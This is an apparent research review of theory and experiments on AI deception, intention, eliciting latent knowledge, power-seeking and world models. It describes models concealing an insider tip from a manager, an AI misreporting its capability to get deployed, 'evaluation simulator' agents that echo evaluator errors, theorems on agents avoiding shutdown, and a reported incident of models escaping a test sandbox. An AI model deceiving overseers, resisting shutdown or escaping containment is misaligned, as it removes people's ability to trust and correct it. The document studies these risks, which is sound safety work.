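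In another conversation, the prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopping if the user had already mentioned a banana but continuing if the user had mentioned an apple. When the prompt added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 hinted at monkeys first and moved on once the user had said "monkey". Alignment theorists could test in the same way whether a model values staying in operation only as a means to something else.

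The last conversation shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. His knowing how to make C-4 was now guaranteed whatever GPT-4 did, and this changed its behaviour, so the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case its ignorance resembles Louis's. Or it may have understood them from the start, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

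The original sentence changed what the user knew and also revealed what the text was about. An experimenter could separate these two effects by naming C-4 in both prompts and varying only whether the user already knows how to make it. Kroiz and colleagues' revised arithmetic prompts also combined them.

### False statements without a deceptive motive

A model can also produce a false and convenient statement by accident. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the program trades and denies it, and anyone judging by the output alone will call it deceitful. But the program has no mechanism that selects the denial for its misleading effect.

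Shkolnikov distinguishes four things: a misleading output, a preference for that output, a preference for misleading people when that is advantageous, and a deceptive strategy that began in the model itself. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next. He tested these distinctions on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose probabilities for each answer he could read directly. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but the data are public and he preregistered four of the five experiments.

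Some studies ask a model to choose a secret number and then treat its changing answers as changing beliefs. Shkolnikov examined this approach by giving each model ten numbered options, telling it to choose one secretly, and inserting "DONE" as its reply. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have made a different secret choice from one run to the next. Its later answers still ranged over all ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned about 99.9% probability to that answer, and the apparent changes of belief almost vanished.

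He then compared the answer each model rated more probable with the answer it output. These can differ because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate procedure usually picks one at random. The models were given a log of 20 events at a factory and answered yes-or-no questions about how often something had occurred. In most cases the selection procedure excluded the false answer because it was too improbable. The false answer remained available in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in these cases about one answer in five was false. False answers appeared even where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. Experimenters can fairly easily avoid mistaking a randomly picked answer for the more probable one by running the same case many times, since the more probable answer will come up more often.

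In a stock-trading scenario based on a 2023 study by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, a model plays Alpha, a trading system that has received a tip about a merger and bought shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks what information the trade was based on. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, and in the other she knows only what Alpha reports. Concealing the tip had no financial effect in either version. Gemma's preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

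These averages combine results that varied widely with wording. The differences were 59 and 25 points when "yes" was the honest answer, but 8 points and 1 point when it was "no". The result is evidence that a model's willingness to conceal something can depend on whether the other person could be fooled, but the size of the effect is a poor measure of how deceptive either model is.

This comparison is close to the test for intention, and Ward and colleagues' definition suggests how to improve it. Shkolnikov made Amy impossible to fool, which also made any denial an obvious lie. The models may have been avoiding an obvious lie rather than responding to the loss of a reason to mislead her. To apply the definition, the experimenter would instead tell the model that Amy will keep believing the trade was clean whatever it reports, which guarantees the intended outcome. If the model then became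 more willing to admit the tip, it would, by that definition, have been concealing the tip to mislead her. A follow-up experiment came fairly close to this because it included cases where Amy would never read the report, but it did not establish that a change in her beliefs explained the original effect.

Shkolnikov calls his framework causal, but he cites none of Ward's papers and uses no influence diagrams. This is disappointing if theorists and experimenters are meant to use the same formal tools, because the two approaches address much the same question. Ward's papers provide a definition that indicates which comparison to make, which Shkolnikov's work lacks, but they lack his direct measure of preference and hundreds of controlled comparisons.

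### Where a deceptive strategy comes from

Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. If the models had been calculating how to achieve this, the objective should have made them conceal more when concealment protected the profits and less when it forfeited them. For questions whose honest answer was "yes", concealment rose in both cases, by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when it protected the profits, and by 3 and 4 when it forfeited them. The models may have been playing a greedy trader without working out which answer would protect the profits. But they also did poorly on checks of their understanding of the rule about profits, so they may have misread it. Shkolnikov presents this comparison as exploratory.

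A further experiment, which Shkolnikov had not preregistered, compared three prompts. The first gave the model only its role. The second added an objective, to preserve the gains, and a rule that a report naming a non-public source would forfeit them. The third also told the model to describe the trade as the result of public analysis and not to mention the source. The third prompt raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen compared with the second. The differences were 36 and 29 points when the models reasoned first and he cut off their reasoning before it revealed the answer.

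Models conceal more when the prompt tells them to, which is hardly surprising. The difference between the first two prompts matters more to theorists, because they worry about an AI that has an objective and works out for itself that deception would serve it. Shkolnikov accepts that his results do not show that models cannot do this.

He sets a demanding standard for the last of his distinctions, because a model's output depends on its training, its prompt and chance, so an objective might always have come from outside the model. He concludes that no experiment he knows of has shown a deceptive objective to be a model's own. He applies the same standard to the July 2026 incident in which models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and compromised outside systems. He regards it as strong evidence of dangerous capability but not of malicious agency.

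This standard is stricter than the theorists' concern requires. Inner misalignment is by definition a product of training, so tracing a deceptive objective to training does not make it less worrying. Developers need to know whether the objective persists when the prompt changes, and experimenters can test that without deciding whose objective it is.

### Honest answers and true answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concerns questions whose answers people cannot check, unlike Alpha's reports, which anyone with the trading log can verify. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem informally in a 2021 report. In June 2026, Korbinian Friedl, Ward, Everitt and two others restated it with causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

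Their simplest example is an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. If nobody records sunshine, the developers cannot reward an answer about sunshine according to whether the sun was shining, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training objective. Such a variable is latent for the developers, meaning they cannot observe it directly, though they may be able to infer it. Astronomers had inferred the position of Neptune from the orbit of Uranus, for example, but the planet was latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846.

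Friedl and colleagues use an objective model, which describes the environment as it is, and a subjective model, which describes what the AI believes about it. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the objective model, and honest if it is the most probable answer in the subjective model, given what the AI has observed. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful. So is a referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct report.

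Honesty in this sense requires only a best guess. An AI that thinks a plan has a 51% chance of being safe answers honestly if it calls the plan safe, even though its developers would want to know about the 49% chance that it isn't. Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models mostly make plain assertions, and they note that questions about probabilities would need a different definition.

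They prove that honest and truthful policies coincide if the AI's observations determine the answer with certainty and the AI is sufficiently capable. The proof uses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt that a sufficiently capable agent has an accurate causal model of its environment. It also assumes that the AI's answers affect nothing except its own score, which is rarely true of a system whose advice people follow.

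If developers had an infallible way to check answers, they could get honesty by rewarding true answers. This would encourage honesty even in an AI that is often wrong, because its best guess is the answer most likely to earn the reward. But the people who give the feedback make mistakes too.

### Why correct feedback may not be enough

Suppose developers train an AI to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Some of the code contains a subtle timing bug that the AI can detect but the engineer may miss. An honest agent reports whether it thinks the code is correct, while an evaluation simulator (Christiano, Cotra and Xu's "human simulator") reports what it expects the engineer to think. The full training set contains 900 ordinary pieces of code, which the engineer always labels correctly, and 100 with the timing bug.

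| Training labels | Honest agent's score | Evaluation simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 pieces, engineer misses every timing bug | 90% | 100% |
| All 1,000 pieces, engineer misses a random 30% of timing bugs | 97% | 97% |
| Only the 900 ordinary pieces | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the AI can learn to predict the engineer's mistakes, and it earns the highest score only by repeating them. Theorem 5.1 generalises this. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. An agent is robustly capable if it finds the policy that earns the most from the evaluator in every version of the environment considered.

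The second row is less troubling because the engineer still catches most of the timing bugs. The simulator therefore predicts that the engineer will catch this one, and it gives the same answers as the honest agent. By the paper's definition, a mistake on a yes-or-no question is learnable only if the AI can identify cases in which the evaluator is more likely to be wrong than right. Developers who cannot eliminate the evaluator's errors can therefore still help by making them less predictable.

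The third row makes the problem hard. The developers have removed every case that the engineer gets wrong, so all the feedback is correct, and both agents get a perfect score. When the AI later sees code with a timing bug that the engineer would miss, the honest agent reports the bug and the simulator approves the code. The developers could not have told from the training scores which agent they had.

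Friedl and colleagues prove this in two steps. Their Lemma 1 concerns any training environment in which two goals lead to the same optimal policies, but to very different ones in some other environment. The CoinRun levels in which the coin was always on the right are one such training environment. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere will be optimal throughout training. A training strategy that rules out no robustly capable agent might therefore produce this one, which will then pursue the second goal in new conditions.

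Theorem 5.2 applies the lemma with "give the true answer" as the first goal and "give the answer the evaluator believes" as the second. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, the two goals agree during training and diverge afterwards, so training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The paper presents this as goal misgeneralisation, a term that Ngo and others dispute, and the label is especially awkward here. The developers reward agreement with the engineer, and the evaluation simulator continues to pursue that. The paper's definition compares an agent's later behaviour with the training objective, so under that definition the honest agent is the one that departs from the objective. The conclusion does not depend on the label, because both agents are optimal in training whichever goal counts as the right one.

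### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to training strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this premise, because developers who cannot rule out an evaluation simulator may end up with one.

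The premise excludes any method known to favour one capable agent over another. For example, developers might reward an AI according to what they find in its internal representations, so two agents with the same behaviour would get different scores. Training also has its own biases. If networks tend to learn simple rules, and reporting the truth is simpler than modelling an engineer who sometimes misses bugs, ordinary feedback might usually produce the honest agent. But if an AI already has a good model of people, this bias could favour the simulator.

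The paper's abstract is therefore a little too strong when it rules out every strategy that depends only on behaviour. Such a strategy could be reliably biased towards honesty, and the theorem would not apply once developers had good reason to believe that it was. The theorem also contains no probabilities, so it applies equally to a method that produces a simulator half the time and to one that might do so once in a million runs.

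This makes the theorem hard to test, because no number of honest agents could disprove a claim about what might happen. Its premise is easier to investigate. An experimenter could train 100 models on the ordinary code, each from different random weights, and then test them on bugs that the engineer misses. If all 100 reported the bugs, the true rate of simulators would probably be below 3% in that setting. The experimenter has to know the right answers in advance, so extending the result to questions that nobody can answer would take a further argument.

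Experimenters were building such tests well before the theorem appeared. Fabien Roger and colleagues published benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering in 2023, and the work of Alex Mallen and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge from "quirky" language models predates the formal statement by more than two years. Friedl and colleagues cite both as examples of research they want more of. The informal 2021 report was evidently clear enough to base experiments on. The formalism has probably helped more with distinctions that are easy to blur in experiments, such as between random errors and learnable ones, or between an AI that is wrong and one that is dishonest.

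### When people and AI have different concepts

Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables. Every question then refers to something in the AI's own model, and the AI always has a best guess about it. They acknowledge that this assumption sets aside ontology mismatch, a difficulty that Christiano, Cotra and Xu raised.

Suppose the AI's model contains no variable for whether code is correct, only detailed predictions of what a program will do with each possible input. For ordinary programs, "it passes the tests", "it does what the author wanted" and "it does nothing harmful" are usually all true or all false, so any of them could translate "correct". They are not all true of a program that returns all the right results but also copies users' passwords to a public file. The AI may predict everything this program does and still have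 no belief about whether it is "correct". The formal definition of honesty then does not apply, because the AI's subjective model assigns no probability to the answer.

The original statement of ELK makes this problem hard to set aside. Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked for a training strategy that gets an AI to report what it knows "no matter how" learning shapes its mind internally, so a method that worked only for minds organised around human concepts would not qualify. Friedl and colleagues themselves ask what honesty would mean when a question refers to nothing in the AI's model of the world.

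The assumption that an AI and its developers share all their concepts does little to weaken the impossibility theorem. If indifferent training cannot guarantee honesty when their concepts match, a mismatch is unlikely to make honesty easier to guarantee. The assumption matters much more for positive results. The proof that capable agents are truthful whenever they are honest depends on shared variables, and so would any solution that researchers found within this framework. Such a solution might work well in a test where the experimenters chose the variables and then fail on an AI that had developed its own.

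*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) offers a possible way to reintroduce the problem. A standard multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) assumes that everyone knows which game they are playing. The paper's version gives each agent its own diagram and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, about those agents' beliefs, and so on.

In their main example, a person decides whether to deploy an AI whose capability is high with probability 10% and low otherwise. The person can see the true capability and is testing whether the AI reports it honestly. The AI wrongly thinks the person is testing for dangerous capabilities and sees only its report. It gets 1 point if the person deploys it and loses 1 otherwise, so it always reports low capability and expects to score 1. When its capability is low, the report is true and the person deploys it.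 When its capability is high, the person sees that the report is false and doesn't deploy it. The AI averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, whereas an honest policy would have averaged 1.

This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the AI thinks it is playing, so an ordinary analysis of either game would miss it. Foxabbott and colleagues find it by starting with what the AI thinks the person expects, working out the best response, and repeating this at each level of belief until they reach the real game. The method could help developers predict how a model will behave when it misjudges the purpose of a test. The paper is theoretical, but experimenters could stage this game with a language model by changing what the prompt says about the evaluator.

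Both Foxabbott and colleagues and Friedl and colleagues suggest using these diagrams for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The AI's diagram could describe program behaviour while the engineer's included a node for correctness, and a researcher could study how the AI and the engineer would each act. In the worked example, however, the two diagrams have the same variables and differ only in an arrow and the person's payoffs. A harder case would also need a rule for translating between diagrams, to determine which of the AI's beliefs would count as an honest answer to the engineer's question. The formalism can represent both sets of concepts, but it does not supply that rule.

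## Do theorems about ideal agents apply to trained ones?

Theorists often reason about agents whose choices are optimal or nearly so. Friedl and colleagues used such an agent to show when honest answers are also true. Trained models are rarely optimal, and developers don't know exactly what goals the models have. This gap matters especially for the claims that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power and that a generally capable agent must have a model of the world.

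### Counting reward functions

Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek power in pursuit of almost any goal, while others thought this fear came from imagining machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, tried to clarify the dispute with a definition. The power of a state is the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

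POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the best total reward the agent can expect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. The factor in front puts the total on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

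Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it switches off for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor that leads to a kitchen and a garden, and it can stay in either forever. If the reward for each place is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

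There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three places where the robot can end up, one to each. Under each assignment, a patient robot heads for the place with the highest reward.

| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. The result would be the same if the rewards were 1,000, 2 and 1, because "off" gets the highest reward in two cases and one of the other places gets it in the other four. A robot that maximized only its next reward would have no tendency to go right, since it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the corridor.

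In the title "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", "tend to" refers to a count of a reward function's rearrangements, which are the ways to give the same rewards to different states. If one branch of the environment contains a copy of the other, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the branch with more options as favour the other. The theorem counts each rearrangement once. It does not establish how often training produces an agent that seeks power, or how often designers choose a reward function that encourages it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards.

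The result applies to shutdown if shutdown is represented as a state the agent can never leave. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will tend to end up in a different state if there are several others it can stay in. If the robot had 99 such states instead of two, being off would be best in only 1% of its cases.

These percentages depend on how an analyst divides the world into states. If the analyst counts ten off states, distinguished by what the robot's memory contains, but only one state each for the kitchen and garden, going left is best in 10 cases out of 12. Describing the kitchen and garden in more detail would probably reverse this again, since a working robot can usually bring about more situations than one that is off. Still, the analyst has to choose the states before the count means anything, much as they have to choose the variables before a causal influence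 diagram does.

The result is also not true by definition. Turner and colleagues built an environment where one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. Power measures how much reward an agent could get on average across reward functions, whereas the optimal action depends only on which action gets more under the agent's own reward function.

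An agent that cannot find all its options can have more power in a place where an optimal agent would have less. Suppose one room has two exits that any agent can find, and another has three, two of them hidden among a vast number of useless doors. With random rewards as before, an optimal agent has a power of 2/3 in the first room and 3/4 in the second. An agent that cannot find the hidden exits still has 2/3 in the first room but only 1/2 in the second, where it effectively has one exit. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the policies an agent knows about. An experimenter testing a real model would need this definition, and would have to find out which options the model could use.

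### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as its goal, can redirect it towards other outcomes. Suppose the robot accepts any place with a reward of at least 2 and picks one at random. This robot is not optimal, but under all six assignments it is at least as likely to go right as left. Turner and Tadepalli show that retargetability is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies in a range of procedures, some of which learn by interacting with their environment. They also discuss learned policies in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

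The condition also suggests that corrigibility would require making a model accept shutdown whatever goal developers gave it, while leaving the rest of its behaviour easy to direct. Developers could not then retarget its response to shutdown, so the argument would not apply.

Turner has become critical of the earlier result. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and says that the retargetability paper, unlike its predecessor, has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training. One version of the earlier paper, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, has a footnote stating the assumption that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals, which it describes as roughly true of chess with a reward for winning and untrue in some other cases. Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimise reward, and *The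 Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this caution applies to the power-seeking theorems too. The theorems can still be useful, since an agent might plan with a goal of its own, but researchers could not then infer that goal from the reward function.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives an agent some goal from the "training-compatible goal set", which contains all the goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown if it faces that choice in a new situation.

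The robot illustrates both the argument and its weak point. Suppose training has taught it to value being off at 0.9, but it has never seen the kitchen or garden, and the values it places on them are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. It avoids shutdown only if at least one of them exceeds 0.9, which happens 19% of the time. With 20 unfamiliar places instead of two, the figure is 88%. Rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown therefore gives less protection as the number of unfamiliar options grows. But this calculation assumes random values, and a trained network might instead value new places much as it values similar ones it has seen. *The Veto Variable* points out that Krakovna and Kramar's argument still relies on an idealisation, which now concerns how the agent's goal is chosen rather than whether the agent is optimal.

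In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that neither the theorems nor the leading informal defence establishes a claim strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. Turner and colleagues largely agree about the theorems, stating that their results do not show that superintelligent AI will seek power, and that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power away from others. The robot in the corridor, for example, keeps its options open without harming anyone.

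*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic, defending a "kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence but not the whole argument for catastrophe. It argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents could gain absolute or near-absolute power. This is plausible because an agent with absolute power could bring about whatever it most wanted, so almost every goal would favour obtaining it if that required little sacrifice, whereas a modest increase in options would help with some goals and hinder others. The theorems may therefore be least informative about the situations in which people can safely test AI.

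A relevant experiment would vary the agent's goal by training many copies of a model on the same rewards from different random starting weights. Each copy would then choose between shutdown and several unfamiliar options. If the share that avoided shutdown rose with the number of options, this would support Krakovna and Kramar's account of how training selects goals. If nearly all the copies accepted shutdown however many options they had, their training would have generalised in a way that the counting argument doesn't cover. The *Instrumental Choices* benchmark studied a similar question, but it varied the conditions around assigned tasks rather than the agent's final goal. *The Veto Variable* reports that researchers have measured power-seeking in gridworlds, but leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a cost.

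### Recovering a causal model from an agent's choices

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem does not prove that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls, though people often cite it as proof. Its conclusion is much weaker, and even a controller that did the same thing in every state could satisfy it. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a more precise claim, that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

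A causal influence diagram represents the task, with one decision and one utility. The agent's decision affects its utility but not the environment, as when a program labels an image. The environment changes through interventions that set a variable or transform its values, including random mixtures of these. The agent knows which intervention has occurred and must respond well without retraining.

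Suppose an agent bets on whether the grass is wet and gets 1 point if it is right. An analyst wants to know how likely the agent thinks wet grass is when it rains, so she makes it rain and arranges for the grass to be dry with probability q regardless. If the agent thinks rain otherwise wets the grass with probability p, it should put the chance of wet grass at (1 − q)p and switch its bet from wet to dry when this falls below 1/2. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

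The analyst next prevents rain and forces the grass to be wet with probability q. The agent now switches its bet from dry to wet at q = 1/3, which implies that the grass is wet 25% of the time without rain. Comparing this with 80% when it rains, the analyst has learned entirely from the agent's bets that rain makes wet grass more likely.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.05 points, it might switch anywhere between about q = 0.34 and q = 0.41, so the analyst's estimate of p could be wrong by about 0.04. With a regret of 0.01, the error is at most about 0.008. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error is proportional to regret when regret is small. Their result covers every variable that influences the utility, whether or not the agent can see it, except in finely tuned environments where a variable makes no difference to the average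 score. If the agent is not quite optimal, the analyst may miss some weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt tested the method in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and measured how the errors in the recovered model depended on the agent's regret. They also proved that, conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

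This is surprising because agents usually train on data that leave causes ambiguous. A model trained only on how often symptoms and diseases occur together cannot determine which causes which. If every patient then takes a drug that suppresses the symptoms, the model must still predict that the disease remains. A doctor faces the same problem after moving to a ward where every patient has already received a treatment, and cannot solve it by experimenting at random.

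Richens and Everitt argue that the theorem makes causal definitions of intention, deception and incentives more practical, because a sufficiently capable agent must have learned the kind of model those definitions require. The theorem makes it reasonable to expect such a model in an extremely adaptable agent, but gives less reason to expect one in a language model that handles some changes well and others badly, since the full result requires competence under interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect agents with narrower abilities to have learned part of the causal model.

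The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment is also awkward, because an AI that could resist shutdown or manipulate people affects its environment. Richens and Everitt thought the restriction mainly simplified the proof. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper whose title claims that robust agents learn causal world models "even under mediation", meaning even when their decisions affect the environment.

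### Recovering a world model from either-or goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions affect their environment. They ask what such an agent must have learned to achieve many goals in one environment, rather than one goal in many environments. They define a world model as estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

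Suppose a robot can press a lift button that works 30% of the time. It is told to press the button ten times and achieve one of two results: either the button works at most r times, or it works more than r times. The robot must commit to one result, and its actions show which. If r is 2, the chance that the button works more than twice is 62%, so a perfect robot chooses that result. If r is 3, the chance that it works at most three times is 65%, so the robot switches to that result. An analyst who sees the switch can infer that the true probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 presses, the range narrows to between 0.296 and 0.306.

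The theorem extends this method to imperfect agents. Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the analyst's estimate. The agent can achieve goals with up to n successive sub-goals, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The error therefore shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or can follow longer sequences of sub-goals. For a transition with a probability of 0.3, the formula gives these limits:

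| Agent's success rate, relative to the best possible | Up to 50 sub-goals | Up to 1,000 sub-goals |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 0.098 | 0.022 |
| At least 10% | 0.293 | 0.065 |

An agent that can succeed at very long tasks must know a good deal about its environment, even if it is unreliable. For agents that almost never fail, the error in that knowledge falls faster as tasks get longer, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n, where δ is the failure rate and n is the task length.

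Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error limit for the better agent with 1,000 sub-goals is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability. The agent could meet the theorem's standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model at all. To reach a goal in one step, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that an analyst can learn nothing about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

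The proof also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Permanent shutdown violates this assumption, as do other traps that make learning theory difficult. Turner and colleagues' shutdown result depends on a state the agent can never leave, so the two theorems cannot both apply to the same environment. This means we cannot simply combine them to argue that a capable agent must understand shutdown and will avoid it.

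Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantees for any of them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle. This is good evidence that the method does not need the theorem's strict conditions, though only for a small environment whose states the experimenters already knew.

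The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy could count as implicitly containing one. The difference between containing this information and using it matters to theorists who worry about deception, because they want to know what an AI believes and how it uses those beliefs. Richens and colleagues can recover something like the agent's own beliefs if they assume that it acts almost optimally according to its own model, but this presupposes that it has a model.

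Other work provides some evidence about whether models use their internal representations. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment with a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the experimenters changed the model's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training. However, Arghal and colleagues could not steer their model by changing the part where they had found its map of the grid.

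Richens and colleagues hope that extracting world models will help people supervise AI systems that understand an environment better than people do. Their method could supply transition probabilities that people have been unable to measure. It is less promising for eliciting latent knowledge, because the analyst has to state every goal using states that the agent fully observes and the analyst can name. An AI could also mislead the analyst by choosing badly on purpose, since the guarantee covers only agents that are trying to succeed.

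To test whether the theorem is relevant to a current model, an experimenter could give the model the either-or goals in a simulated environment whose probabilities she knows, then estimate those probabilities from its choices. It would support the theorem's relevance if the estimates became more accurate as the model mastered longer tasks. If a model did well on long practical tasks but chose erratically between the two results, the theorem would still be true, but its definition of competence would not describe what makes that model capable. The experimenter could also ask the model to state the probabilities and compare its answers with its choices. A discrepancy might mean that the model has learned more than it reports, but it could equally mean that the model is bad at describing what it has learned.

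*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites both of Richens's theorems and *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026), by Altair, Alfred Harwood and Jose Faustino. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends Richens's later theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. Researchers in agent foundations and causal modelling are thus exchanging results, though so far these are mostly theorems.

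### What behaviour leaves open

A capable agent's choices may reveal its model of the world, but Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even careful observation in old conditions sometimes tells developers little about what the agent will do in new ones. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, that observers know the utility, and that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its original environment. They call such an agent "grounded".

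Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Observers see how well each one works for patients with and without healthy blood pressure. The AI then moves to a hospital where every patient takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Two different causal models fit all the original observations exactly:

| Patients | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
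| Original, healthy blood pressure (40%) | 50% | 100% |
| Original, unhealthy blood pressure (60%) | 33% | 33% |
| All on the second drug, according to one model | 20% | 80% |
| All on the second drug, according to the other model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment B in the new hospital, and an AI with the second will choose A. Both would have behaved identically in the original hospital, so no amount of data from there could have distinguished them.

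The reason is that 60% of the patients have never had healthy blood pressure, and observers don't know how the AI expects them to respond once the drug changes it. Among the other 40%, treatment B has an advantage of 50 percentage points, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to its overall advantage. The unfamiliar 60% could add or subtract up to 0.6, so the AI's estimate of B's advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. If more than two-thirds of the original patients had healthy blood pressure and responded as this 40% did, the whole range would be positive, and observers could be certain that the AI would choose B.

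Tests that observe only behaviour are informative when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. If the new condition never occurred there, the range runs from −1 to 1 and observers can rule out nothing. "Nobody will check what the AI does" might be such a condition if every test involved checking. Bellot and colleagues prove a related result, that observers cannot rule out any decision by an AI that learns that part of its environment has changed but not how.

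Observing the AI in several environments narrows the range. Behaviour can reveal a full causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem because the analyst sees how the agent responds to every relevant intervention, but the medical AI remains unpredictable because the hospital's observers see it in only one environment. Evidence as complete as the analyst's would include tests of the AI in the conditions of interest, which developers cannot run when deployment differs from any test they can set up.

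Hidden goals add to the uncertainty. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own idea of health, and at least 90% of the patients whom doctors count as cured are also healthy by this standard. The range for the advantage it sees in B then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. Observers would still need a reason to believe the 90% figure, and if they know nothing about how the AI's goal relates to the one they measured, they can conclude nothing. This is close to the theorists' worry about inner misalignment, and the calculation shows how an assumption about the learned goal would affect what a test could establish.

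Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that its decision would have had the same value for a person from a different group. Any observed behaviour is consistent with the AI believing that its decision is fair in this sense and with it believing otherwise. Observers can infer somewhat more about the AI's beliefs about harm, because success rates limit how many people it could believe would have been better off under another decision.

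These results concern what is logically possible, and real models may be much more predictable. The second causal model in the medical example requires patients to respond to the drug in a rather contrived way, and training might rarely produce an AI that believes it. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about causal structure narrow the range, which is one practical use for a diagram. Evidence from a model's activations about how it represents the unfamiliar case could also narrow the range.

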